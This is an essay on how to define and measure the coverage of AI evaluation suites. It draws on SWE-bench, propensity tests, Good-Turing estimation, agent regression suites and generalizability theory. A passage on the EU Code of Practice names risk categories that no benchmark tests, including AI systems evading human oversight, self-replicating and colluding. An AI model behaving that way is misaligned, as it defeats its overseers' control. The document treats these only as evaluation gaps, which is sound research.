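# How to define the coverage of an AI evaluation suite

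## What coverage means and what it is measured against

An AI evaluation suite is a set of test cases that people run an AI system through to learn how it will behave elsewhere. The suite is small compared with the very large range of situations it stands for. Coverage is the usual word for how well the suite represents that range, but evaluators have not settled on a definition.

### From items to target situations

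SWE-bench Verified, a much-cited test of AI coding agents, is a good example because *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) analyzes it in detail. It contains 500 real issues, most of them bug reports, from twelve open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch. The patch succeeds if the automated tests that failed because of the bug now pass and those that passed before still pass. An issue together with its tests is one item, meaning a test case with its scoring rule. One of the simpler items comes from sympy, a mathematics library. Annotators judged that it would take under fifteen minutes to fix, and the human fix changed five lines. The 500 items form the suite, though a suite can also combine several benchmarks.

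Suppose an agent solves 300 of the 500. Its score is 60%, and the tempting claim is that it can resolve about 60% of the issues that working programmers would hand it. Those issues, taken at the frequencies with which programmers meet them, are the target situations. In symbols, let $p(s)$ be the frequency of situation $s$ and $R(s)$ the agent's chance of success in it. The claim concerns

$$\mu=\sum_s p(s)\,R(s),$$

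whereas the suite yields only the average of the observed results, $m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a solved item and 0 for a failed one. Several steps lead from $m$ to $\mu$, and some are much shakier than others.

The easiest generalization is from these 500 issues to more issues of the same sort. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US standards institute, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark includes only some of those questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If the 500 issues were independent draws from their universe, a score of 60% would have a 95% margin of error of about four percentage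 points either way, which most people could accept.

The scoring rule also affects how to interpret a score. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines what a 60% score means for real issues. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions for the study. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. At that rate, a 60% score corresponds to roughly 30% mergeable fixes. METR cautions that this does not show a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because the agents, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, could not revise their work after feedback as a human would. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests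 in a pull request can also be too strict, because their writers meant them to check one particular change and not every correct solution.

The mix of work also matters. Django, a web framework, supplies nearly half of the items. A hypothetical agent that solves 80% of Django issues and 40% of the others would score about 60% on the suite, but a firm with no Django code should expect a score closer to 40%. Finally, the system in use may differ from the one tested. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Brand and Denain measured 33% for the model DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own scaffold, whereas its developer had reported 57.6% with another.

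*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why adding more items of the same kind would not close these gaps. A set of results always fits several descriptions. Success on SWE-bench Verified fits "fixes Python bugs", but it also fits "fixes small, clearly described bugs in famous libraries". The two descriptions agree on every benchmark item but differ on a vague request inside a private codebase. Five hundred more issues chosen by the same rule might not show which description is right. Reynolds concludes that it makes no sense to grade the benchmark itself, because only a specific inference from its results to particular unobserved cases can be supported or unsupported. The same must hold for coverage. A suite can cover small fixes in popular libraries well and commercial software development badly, so the claim that it "has good coverage" is incomplete unless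 it names the target situations.

He adds that support for each step does not guarantee support for the whole chain, because the conclusion of one step may not be the premise of the next. For example, METR's maintainers judged older agents on three projects, while a firm's own trial might use a newer agent on its own code. Both can be sound without either being a premise for the other. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) makes a similar argument about medicine. It argues that benchmarks are necessary but not sufficient for predicting performance in deployment, and that even a well-designed benchmark cannot establish whether its proxy outcome resembles the real one.

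### Capability and propensity

The example so far concerns a capability, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes as what a system can do. A propensity is what a system tends to do when it could act in several ways. For example, it may tend to take risks, flatter the user or answer questions it knows nothing about. Whether a suite measures capabilities or propensities affects what it has to contain.

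Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put it in a formula. For a capability they use a standard model from educational testing,

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the item's difficulty, $a$ the steepness of the transition, and $\sigma$ a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, so that success is likely only when $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$:

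$$P(\text{success})\propto\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big).$$

In their example, a system that likes red things has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight liking for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can like red a good deal and still choose correctly.

A single unchanged tendency produces success on some items and failure on others, so the average depends on which items the designer included. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticize the usual single propensity score for this reason. Capability scores also depend on the mix of items, but ordering the items by difficulty helps somewhat, because a system that solves hard problems of a given kind will usually solve easier ones. Propensity suites have no such ordering. Capability scores can't substitute for it either,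 if *PropensityBench* (2025) is right that general capability is "largely decoupled" from how safely models behave under pressure.

### How Apollo Research posed the question

Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* in January 2024. The post lists questions that a mature field of evaluation should be able to answer, including how much of a system's potential input space an evaluation covered. The minimal case is an evaluation with a single prompt and no paraphrases of it (rewording a prompt can change a model's answer). Its open research questions include whether evaluators have broad coverage of "the distribution in question", whether they could achieve it at different levels of abstraction, from rewording one question to asking an entirely different one about the same property, and whether they could quantify their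 confidence in that coverage. The post proposes no method for doing so and describes itself as a call for action.

The post switches between two ideas here, an input space and a distribution. An input space is the set of everything a user could type. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), there are about $10^{94}$ possible inputs just twenty tokens long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and any suite covers almost none of them. A distribution weights each input by how often it comes up, so common requests count for a lot and gibberish for almost nothing. The distribution is the more usable idea, but it also requires someone to know the weights and decide when two inputs are similar enough for one to stand for the other.

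A commenter on the LessWrong version, *We need a science of evals*, argued that the post had its emphasis wrong. The commenter wrote that prediction is the guiding aim of a science, and that the core problem with language models is how little anyone can predict about them, including whether a model can do something, which methods help or hurt it, and when an ability will appear. They suggested collecting cases where one result predicts another, even unimportant cases, because understanding may grow from them. They worried that readers would instead conclude that the field needs standardised numbers to show to serious people. One author replied that better predictions had been the point, with policy and standards following from them, and that the post would be "net negative" if people mainly took the other message from it.

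The commenter and the author also disagreed about what evaluations should try to establish. The commenter thought "here is a setup where the model did Y" was much easier to establish than "no setup exists in which it does Y", and often sufficient to influence policy. On this view, aircraft are safe because engineers know the conditions they will fly in. The author replied that people will treat clean results as reassurance whatever caveats come with them, especially when a product launch depends on it, so evaluators should deal with the problem from the start. This seems to me only a partial reply, because it explains why evaluators need negative claims but doesn't show that they can support them.

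### Average, worst case, ranking and rate

Apollo Research also asks whether an evaluation tests for average-case or worst-case behaviour. More generally, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends that evaluators first state the inference they intend to draw, including whether it concerns a model's error or its rank, and then the conditions under which it holds. If the evidence does not fully support the inference, they should narrow it. Four kinds of claim are very common.

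A claim about an average concerns $\mu$, so the suite should weight situations by how often they occur in use. A blind spot that accounts for one use in a thousand hardly affects the average.

A worst-case claim is that $R(s)$ stays above some floor for every $s$ in the target, however rare. A single counterexample disproves it, and the same blind spot may hide one. A representative sample is a poor way to test such a claim. Good coverage instead means searching hard where failure is most likely, so the suite will not resemble ordinary use.

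Ranking models requires less from a suite than measuring their absolute performance. To show that model A beats model B, the suite need only preserve the sign of $\mu_A-\mu_B$. If maintainers would reject half of the passing patches from every agent, the 60% is badly wrong as an absolute score, but the order of the agents stays the same. The order can change when the missing situations favour one model over another.

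A rate claim is a claim about how often a named behaviour occurs. Apollo Research gives the example of a guarantee that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use. A rate is mathematically an average, but the interesting rates are tiny, so bounding them takes many draws. If 500 independent draws from normal use produce zero failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. Supporting the 1 in 10,000 claim would take about 30,000 draws without a failure.

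### Correlation and prediction error

Two statistics do most of the work when people try to show that a suite stands for something beyond itself. Both start from pairs of results $(x_j,y_j)$, say the score of model $j$ on the suite and its success rate in use. Correlation expresses how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)(y_j-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j (y_j-\bar y)^2}},$$

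with $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ the averages. It runs from $-1$ through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Prediction error expresses how far off the forecasts are. If $\hat y_j$ is the forecast of $y_j$ from the suite, the mean absolute error over $k$ cases is

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lvert\hat y_j-y_j\rvert,$$

and it only counts as evidence of predictability if nobody used the $y_j$ in making the forecasts.

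A suite's scores can correlate perfectly with success rates in use and still predict them badly, or correlate poorly and predict them well. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on a suite and succeed in use 30, 35 and 40% of the time. The correlation is 1, but the scores, read as forecasts, are wrong by 35 points on average. Halving every score would fix this, but finding that rule takes some results from use, which are often what is missing. Now suppose the scores are 89, 90 and 91 and the success rates are 90, 91 and 89%. The correlation is $-0.5$ and the average error is 1.3 points, so this second suite is useless for ranking the models but excellent for supporting a claim about their average success rate.

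### Correlation across what?

A reported correlation also leaves open what the index $j$ counts, and there are at least three possibilities.

The correlation between two tests can be computed across models, with each point showing one model's scores on both tests. A high $r$ then means that models that do better on one test tend to do better on the other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses the correlations among 56 capability and safety benchmarks to check whether tests of the same concept agree, as they should, and whether tests of different concepts stay distinct.

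The correlation $r$ can be computed across items for a single model. Each point might pair an item with its paraphrase, and a high $r$ would then mean that success on one goes with success on the other. This requires item-level results, which developers often don't release. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that the lack of these results makes the validity problems of benchmarks worse.

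Or it can count categories of behaviour, such as flattery, deception and unsafe advice, again for a single model. Each category has a forecast rate and an observed rate. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which aims to forecast how often behaviours occur in use, allows this kind of comparison.

A high value on one of these axes implies very little about the others. If three models score 20%, 50% and 80% on each of two tests, the correlation across models is 1. Yet the middle model may fail a random half of the items on both tests, in which case its failure on one item carries no information about its result on the next. A near-perfect correlation between tests therefore does not imply that one bad response predicts another. Correlations across categories can mislead for a different reason. Some behaviours are common in every model and others are rare in every model, so a forecaster who gave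 all models identical rates would still get a high correlation across categories without having learned how any one model differs from the rest.

### The candidate definitions

Part of the vocabulary for coverage already exists in the theory of testing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes content validity (does the test span the whole of what it claims to measure?) from criterion validity (does the score correlate with something outside the test, and in particular does it predict performance in deployment?). The definitions of coverage in circulation split these up further:

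- Coverage is the share of the target situations, by kind or by frequency, that has items in the suite.
- Coverage is the strength of the correlation, across models, between results on the suite and other results of interest.
- Coverage is the accuracy with which results on the suite predict a model's scores on tests outside it.
- Coverage is the accuracy with which they predict what a model will do in a single new situation, given the features of that situation.
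- Coverage is the accuracy with which they predict how often a behaviour will occur in use.
- Coverage is whatever makes the evidence sufficient for a particular decision, such as whether to release a system, given the cost of getting that decision wrong.

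## Coverage as the share of situations represented

Under the most literal definition of coverage, the evaluator lists the kinds of situation that the claim is about, assigns each item in the suite to one or more of them, and counts how many kinds have at least one item. Weighting each kind by how often it comes up in use gives the share of use that the suite covers.

The idea comes from educational testing, where it is called content validity. People who set a chemistry exam plan which topics to include and how many questions each topic should get, then ask chemistry teachers whether the questions match the plan. This check doesn't require any exam results, so an evaluator can likewise work out the coverage of an AI suite before running any models on it. However, the experts have to agree on what the subject contains. For example, a depression questionnaire that asks only about mood looks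 complete to someone who thinks depression is a matter of mood, but incomplete to someone who thinks it also involves behaviour.

### Counting kinds and weighting them

Suppose a shop wants to test an assistant that answers customers' messages. It sorts the messages into ten kinds and has items for eight of them. The two missing kinds are late deliveries, at 25% of messages, and refunds, at 15%. (The designers may have skipped them because the right answer depends on live order data, which is awkward to put into a test.) Coverage is then 80% by kind but only 60% by frequency. If there are $K$ kinds, $w_k$ is the share of use that falls in kind $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 if the suite has an item of that kind and 0 if not, the two figures are

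$$C_{\text{kind}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k c_k,\qquad C_{\text{use}}=\sum_k w_k\,c_k.$$

The same weights turn failure rates for each kind, $f_k$, into an overall failure rate:

$$F=\sum_k w_k\,f_k.$$

Suppose the assistant fails on 2% of messages in each of the eight tested kinds. These kinds contribute 0.6 × 2%, or 1.2 percentage points, to $F$. Late deliveries and refunds could contribute anything from 0 to 40 points, so the suite shows only that $F$ is between 1.2% and 41.2%. The width of this range is $1-C_{\text{use}}$ even if the tested rates are exactly right, which gives the weighted figure a clear meaning that the unweighted one lacks. Quoting 2% as the overall rate assumes that the assistant fails as often on the untested kinds as on the tested ones. If it fails on 20% of messages of the untested kinds, $F$ is 9.2%.

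A suite's ordinary average instead weights each kind by its share of items, so Django issues, which make up nearly half of SWE-bench Verified, get nearly half the weight. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) gives the example of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions dominated by biology. It proposes a measure called Harmony, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a benchmark's subdomains are similar in size and a model does about equally well on all of them. A low score is a useful warning, but an even spread of items is representative only if use is even too. A biology-heavy suite would be about right for a tutoring service whose pupils mostly ask about biology.

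Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting results for each kind, so that others can apply the weights of the use they care about. Reweighting corrects for a suite that has too many items of some kinds and too few of others, but it can't make up for a kind with no items, and it is noisy when a common kind has few. If a kind that makes up a quarter of all use has only four items, one changed result moves $F$ by more than six points. If those items are close variants of one another, they may be equivalent to fewer than four independent items.

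### Estimating what the list leaves out

So far we have treated the ten kinds as a complete list, but such lists are rarely complete. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total frequency of everything that does not appear in a sample, and there is a simple way to estimate it. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Geneticists now use the missing mass to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

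The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, $N_1$, divided by the sample size:

$$\hat M=\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

Suppose the shop draws 500 messages at random and sorts them into 60 kinds, of which 20 contain a single message. A suite with items for all 60 kinds would still miss an estimated 20/500, or about 4%, of use. This works because a message removed at random from the 500 has a 4% chance of being one of those 20, in which case its kind doesn't appear among the other 499. The removed message is equivalent to a new random draw, so 4% estimates the share of use that a sample of 499 misses. The difference between 499 and 500 hardly matters. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size.

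The true missing mass also depends on which situations happen to be drawn. A theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) limits how likely it is to be far above its expected value. With 500 draws, the chance that it is ten percentage points or more above is under 1%. This is reassuring, but ten points is a large margin when the estimate is 4%.

All of this assumes independent random draws from one fixed distribution, and the items in a test suite aren't chosen that way. If its designers write two items for every kind of situation they can think of, there are no singletons and the formula returns zero, no matter how many kinds they missed. The sample therefore has to come from actual use, but it can still be misleading. One customer who sends thirty messages about the same odd problem makes a rare kind look common, and last month's messages don't include the new kinds that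 a new product will bring.

The estimate also depends on how finely the shop divides messages into kinds. If every distinct wording is its own kind, nearly all 500 messages are singletons and the estimated missing mass is near 100%. With only three kinds ("before purchase", "after purchase", "other"), it is zero. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but Good-Turing can account for unseen kinds only after someone has decided what counts as a kind.

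### Mapping benchmarks to uses, jobs and rules

Several groups have taken inventories of this sort for published benchmarks, and their results differ partly because they start from different lists.

*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose which situations to check. The tool searches about 70,000 items from more than twenty benchmark suites. The user enters a use, such as "organic chemistry", and a language model writes a few sample test questions for it. The tool then finds the existing items closest in meaning to those samples, and another model call removes the obviously off-topic ones. To look for gaps, the researchers took 20 broad skills and varied each in a single respect, such as the programming language in "write a function in Python". A model then judged 87% of the retrieved items fully relevant for Python, 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go.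 In creative writing, the share ranged from 76% for fantasy to 52% for historical fiction. A high "coding" score on these suites is therefore largely evidence about a few languages.

These percentages measure how relevant the retrieved items were, not how many Go items the pool contains, so a poor search could produce the same pattern. A plain keyword search showed the same trends, which makes that explanation less likely. Using a model as the judge is a bigger worry. Ten practitioners checked the relevance of retrieved items, and for broad topics, skills and applications their average ratings were within about 0.1 of the model's on a scale from 0 to 1. For uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, the practitioners gave 0.58 and the model 0.88. The practitioners also often disagreed with each other, mostly over whether an item was relevant or only partly relevant, so assigning items to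 kinds takes judgement even when people do it.

O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of jobs and work activities, provides a ready-made list of occupations against which to measure coverage. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to map about 10,000 tasks to O\*NET, sampled from the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks for AI agents. The sampled tasks covered 56.5% of the work domains and 85.4% of the skills. Skill coverage is higher because a task such as booking a meeting belongs to one small part of one occupation but may draw on several skills that hundreds of other occupations also use. The percentages match 13 of O\*NET's 23 job families and 35 of the 41 skills at the finest level the study used. The study also lists 743 occupations that involve computer work, so dividing the domains more finely could give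 a quite different coverage figure.

The number of tasks in a benchmark was a poor guide to how many domains it covered. GDPval, with 220 tasks, included tasks from 47.8% of the domains, whereas WebShop, with 12,251, included tasks from 8.7%. Wang and colleagues also compared the distribution of tasks with employment. Programming and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but account for 7.6% of US jobs. Management made up 1.4% of the mapped examples and legal work 0.3%, even though the researchers classify 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital.

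Whether this is a fault depends on the claim being made. Employment figures count people in jobs, but an agent's target situations are the tasks people give it, and many of those tasks currently involve code.

Another list comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act and names 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that developers of the most powerful models should consider. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to assign 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to these 22 categories, after checking its labels against experts' labels on 597 of the questions. Five categories received no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict with other AI systems.

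By the unweighted count, the six benchmarks cover 17 of 22 categories, or 77%. That figure greatly overstates their coverage. Autonomy counts as covered with only five questions, and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats with only 17. Processing several media, such as images and sound, appears to be the best-covered capability, with 9,502 questions. But 6,649 of those come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and mostly just describe a picture or diagram in words. The roughly 800 questions on misalignment with human values mostly test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams.

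Prandi and colleagues also report coverage by type of risk, with 88.2% for harmful manipulation and 0.4% for loss of control. These figures are the share of questions that bear on each risk, rather than the share of each risk that has questions. Adding ten thousand questions about bias would lower the figure for loss of control without removing a single test of it. Similarly, the 88.2% does not mean that the suite has nearly exhausted the subject of manipulation.

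The zeros are more robust than the percentages, since a moderate rate of labelling errors would hardly change them, but they describe only six public benchmarks. The study left out coding and mathematics tests, and it acknowledges that developers also commission specialised evaluations from groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Weighting by frequency would help little with this list, because almost no ordinary conversation involves a model copying itself to another server, and $w_k$ would be close to zero for the category that worries the regulator most. One can multiply each weight by the harm a failure would do, but the result then depends on estimates of harm that nobody has measured. For a worst-case claim, it makes more sense to drop the weights and treat every empty category as a gap.

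### Coverage in processors and programs

Computer engineers face a simpler version of this problem. Simulating a new processor on a long program takes a long time, so they often run the program on a shorter input and hope the short run represents the long one. Unlike AI evaluators, they can record everything that happens in both runs. *Control-Flow Profiling for Workload Representativeness* (Madhav, 2026) does this for SPEC CPU, a standard collection of programs for measuring processors.

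The kinds here are basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions that always run from start to finish without a jump. Let $T$ be the set of blocks that the short run executes, $R$ the set that the long run executes, and $n_R(k)$ the number of times the long run executes block $k$. Then

$$C_{\text{kind}}=\frac{|T\cap R|}{|R|},\qquad C_{\text{use}}=\frac{\sum_{k\in T\cap R}n_R(k)}{\sum_{k\in R}n_R(k)}.$$

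For a circuit-design program called 729.abc, the short run reached 35.7% of the blocks, and those blocks made up 48.8% of the long run's execution. These two percentages correspond to the shop's two figures.

Programs also go through phases, for example reading data and then searching it. To see which phases the short run covers, Madhav cuts both runs into slices of a billion instructions and describes each slice by how often it executes each block. He then measures the distance between every slice of one run and every slice of the other. A phase of the long run is uncovered if it has no close match in the short run. In 735.gem5, a simulator of computer hardware, several of the long run's main phases had no counterpart in the short run.

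High coverage can mislead even with data this good. In another pair of runs of 729.abc, the first run reached blocks that made up 99.986% of the second's execution, but the two runs spent their time in very different places. Phases that dominated one run were brief in the other. Madhav measures this difference with the total variation distance, which is 0 when two frequency distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Here it was 0.862. An evaluation suite can likewise include every kind of item but in the wrong proportions.

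Coverage here also depends on the choice of kinds. For the fluid-dynamics program 519.lbm, the short run covered 99.0% of the long run's execution when Madhav counted blocks, but only 51.5% when he counted calls from one function to another. Measurement noise doesn't explain gaps this large. When he repeated runs of three programs on the same input, the distance between repeats never exceeded 0.0002, whereas the distance between short and long inputs was at least 0.39. Madhav refuses to certify a short run from any single figure and advises engineers to test it on the decision they have to make.

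Ordinary software testing has a similar measure, code coverage, which is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which code coverage reaches 100% but the tests miss a fault. A programmer asks a language model for a function that averages the whole numbers from $n$ to $m$ and returns −1 if $n$ is greater than $m$. The generated function omits the check for $n$ greater than $m$. Two ordinary tests execute every statement in it. A third test, with $n$ greater than $m$, exposes the fault but adds nothing to code coverage, because the function has no statement for that case. Any list of kinds of situation taken from the product being tested has the same limitation, since it leaves out cases that the product omits.

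Tambon and colleagues instead draw their list of requirements from the request. They ask a language model whether a test follows from the request, then steer the model's attention towards one requirement. If the model becomes more confident in its answer, they count that requirement as covered. On two sets of small programming problems, tests written to raise this measure caught 49% and 57% of the faults, compared with 18% and 24% for tests written to raise code coverage. Although the method relies on changes in the model's confidence and the programs are short, the gap is large for what is essentially a change in what the list contains.

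### How much one defect can move a score

An AI agent's instructions are also a specification, and developers increasingly have a model write the test suite from them. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) tested how well such suites detect when an agent gets worse, using τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. A model extracted 30 requirements from an airline's policy and wrote three scenarios for each: a routine case, an edge case and one labelled "adversarial-benign". The resulting suite of 90 scenarios therefore had complete coverage of the requirements the model had listed. Yadav then damaged the agent in seven ways and counted a defect as detected if the pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. The generated suite detected one of the seven defects,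 and a hand-written suite of 50 tasks detected none.

Much of this follows from a limit on how far one defect can lower a suite's score. Suppose a suite has $N$ scenarios and, before the defect is introduced, the agent passes $b$ of those that involve the part that the defect will break. Scenarios the agent already fails can't get worse, and the defect doesn't affect the rest. At worst, all $b$ passes become failures, so the score falls by at most $b/N$. For four of the five airline defects that Yadav could trace to particular scenarios, this ceiling was at or below ten points on both suites. One of the four defects deleted the airline's rule on cancelling within 24 hours. The "complete" list had omitted that rule, so none of the 90 generated scenarios tested it and the ceiling there was zero.

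The table gives some of the results, with changes in percentage points.

| Defect | Suite | Scenarios involved | Ceiling $b/N$ | Change in whole score | Change on scenarios involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation tool removed | Airline, generated | 12 of 90 | 9 | −8 | −67 |
| Cancellation tool removed | Airline, hand-written | 7 of 50 | 6 | +4 | −43 |
| Policy cut to its first 40% | Airline, generated | 51 of 90 | 49 | −2 | −8 |
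| Agent always transfers to a human | Airline, generated | 9 of 90 | 10 | −14 | −11 |
| Agent always transfers to a human | Retail, hand-written | 0 of 48 | 0 | −17 | none to measure |

When the cancellation tool was removed from the hand-written airline suite, every task that had passed by relying on it failed. Yet the total number of passes rose from 25 to 27, because random variation on the other tasks outweighed the losses. The overall score may be enough to support a claim about average performance, but it can't be used to tell whether something broke. Yadav therefore recommends scoring each part of the suite separately.

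The ceiling limits only the effect that passes through the scenarios traced to the defect. An observed change can exceed it because of noise or because the tracing missed something. The tracing missed something when Yadav made the agent hand every customer to a human. The behaviour spread through conversations unrelated to the transfer rules, and the retail score fell by 17 points on a suite with a traced coverage of zero. Truncating the policy, by contrast, involved more than half the scenarios but barely changed the score.

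More varied scenarios helped only when they included the kind of situation that exposes the defect. With the suite held at 30 scenarios, routine cases alone detected none of the seven defects. Random mixtures of all three types detected a defect in six of 140 attempts, and five of those six detections were of the transfer defect, which unusual requests tend to expose. Varying the simulated customers' personalities had no clear effect, partly because the suites with more personalities were also larger. These numbers are small and come from one researcher's pilot, which used one agent model and one version of each defect per domain. Yadav also devised some of the comparisons after seeing the main results.

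Yadav's reruns also show that a suite can include tasks for a tool without being able to detect the tool's loss on most of them. Seven hand-written airline tasks involved the cancellation tool. The undamaged agent had already failed four of them, so only three could reveal the loss. When Yadav ran all seven three more times, the undamaged agent passed 3 of 21 attempts, all on the same task. A count of tasks would therefore give seven tests of cancellation, although only one could show that the tool was missing.

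The scoring rule can also prevent an item from detecting a failure. Some of Yadav's scenarios pass if the booking records end up in the right state, so when the right outcome is to change nothing, an agent that transfers the customer without trying to help also passes. On the generated retail suite, this automatic check showed no drop from the transfer defect, while scoring by a model that read the conversation transcripts showed a drop of 20 points.

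## Why one test case may not predict the next

As with Yadav's seven cancellation tasks, the number of items in a suite is a poor guide to how much evidence the suite provides. That depends on why results differ between items. Education researchers work this out with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. The theory treats a test score as a sample of the scores that the same person could have got with other tasks, on other days or from other examiners, and estimates how much each of these contributes to the variation.

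### Five sources of variation

Suppose the shop is choosing between two assistants to handle customers' messages. Assistant A handles 90% of refund requests correctly and 50% of messages about late deliveries. Assistant B handles 60% and 80%. Both average 70%, and together they average 75% on refunds and 65% on deliveries. If refunds were easier by the same amount for both assistants, each would score 75% and 65%, but all four scores differ from those figures by 15 points. These differences are the model-by-item interaction, the part of the variation that arises because the items that are hard for one model may be easier for another. A would lead by 30 points on a test with only refunds, and B would lead by 30 points on a test with only deliveries.

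In symbols, the result of model $j$ on item $i$, with wording $k$ and on run $t$, is

$$X_{jikt}=\mu+M_j+I_i+(MI)_{ji}+W_{jik}+E_{jikt}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $M_j$ is how much better than average the model is, and $I_i$ is how much easier than average the item is. $(MI)_{ji}$ is the interaction between model and item, $W_{jik}$ is the effect of the wording on this model, and $E_{jikt}$ is the difference between one run and the next. The variances are $V_m$ for models, $V_i$ for items, $V_{mi}$ for the interaction, $V_w$ for wording and $V_e$ for repeat runs.

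If the aim is to rank the models, $V_i$ drops out, because every model takes the same items and a hard item lowers all their scores equally. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason, and reports that doing so can reveal differences several times smaller. The interaction doesn't cancel in this way, but it shrinks as the number of items $n$ grows. The generalizability coefficient for a ranking is

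$$G=\frac{V_m}{V_m+V_{mi}/n}.$$

$G$ runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the expected correlation, across models, between scores on this suite and scores on another suite of $n$ items from the same pool. Suppose $V_m=1$ and $V_{mi}=4$. With one item, $G$ is $1/(1+4)$, or 0.2, so the ranking of models on one item is a poor guide to their ranking on the next. With 16 items, $G$ is $1/(1+0.25)$, or 0.8, which researchers conventionally accept as reliable. Reaching 0.9 would take 36 items.

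For a claim about a model's absolute success rate, the denominator includes $V_i$ again and becomes $V_m+(V_i+V_{mi})/n$, because a suite that happens to contain easy items will overstate every model's success rate.

$G$ also depends on which models are compared. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) scored 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt set-ups) on four sets of items. When the comparison was restricted to ten leading models, differences between systems fell to 1.9–4.2% of the variation on three of the four sets. A suite that separates strong models from weak ones can therefore be little help in choosing among the best.

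### Schoolchildren, sailors and Marines

The numbers above are invented, but the real ones for people are no better. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) examined tests in which people carry out a practical task while an examiner watches or reads their notes. In one study, fifth- and sixth-grade pupils found out which paper towel absorbed the most water, used batteries and bulbs to identify the contents of sealed boxes, and tested whether sow bugs prefer damp or dark places. The paper also used military data from Navy machinists working in an engine room and Marine riflemen doing jobs such as setting up a helicopter landing zone.

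| Assessment | Person-by-task share of variation | $G$ with one task | Tasks needed for $G$ of about 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California state science | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

In all five cases the largest source of error was the interaction between person and task. Examiners contributed little error, although many people had expected them to be the weak point, and one well-trained examiner was usually enough. The formula reproduces the first row. A $G$ of 0.15 with one task means the error is 5.7 times $V_m$, so it takes about 23 tasks to reduce the error to a quarter of $V_m$. Shavelson and colleagues suggest that the state science test may have done better because it specified the steps pupils should follow, although its pupils were also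 different.

Medical educators call the same problem case specificity. A doctor who handles one simulated patient well may do badly with the next, which is one reason clinical examinations tend to use many short cases.

Some of this large interaction between person and task may instead be inconsistency over time. If everyone does each task once, the two can't be told apart. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a 1999 follow-up, takes up this objection, which Cronbach and others raised in 1997. In a smaller part of the science study, 26 pupils did two of the tasks in May and again in October. The stable person-by-task interaction accounted for 32% of the variation, but another 59% came from pupils who did better on one task in May and on the other in October.

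The same applies to AI suites. With one wording and one run per item, $V_{mi}$, $V_w$ and $V_e$ all end up in a single number. With $K$ wordings of each item and $T$ runs of each wording, the error in a ranking is

$$\frac{V_{mi}}{n}+\frac{V_w}{nK}+\frac{V_e}{nKT},$$

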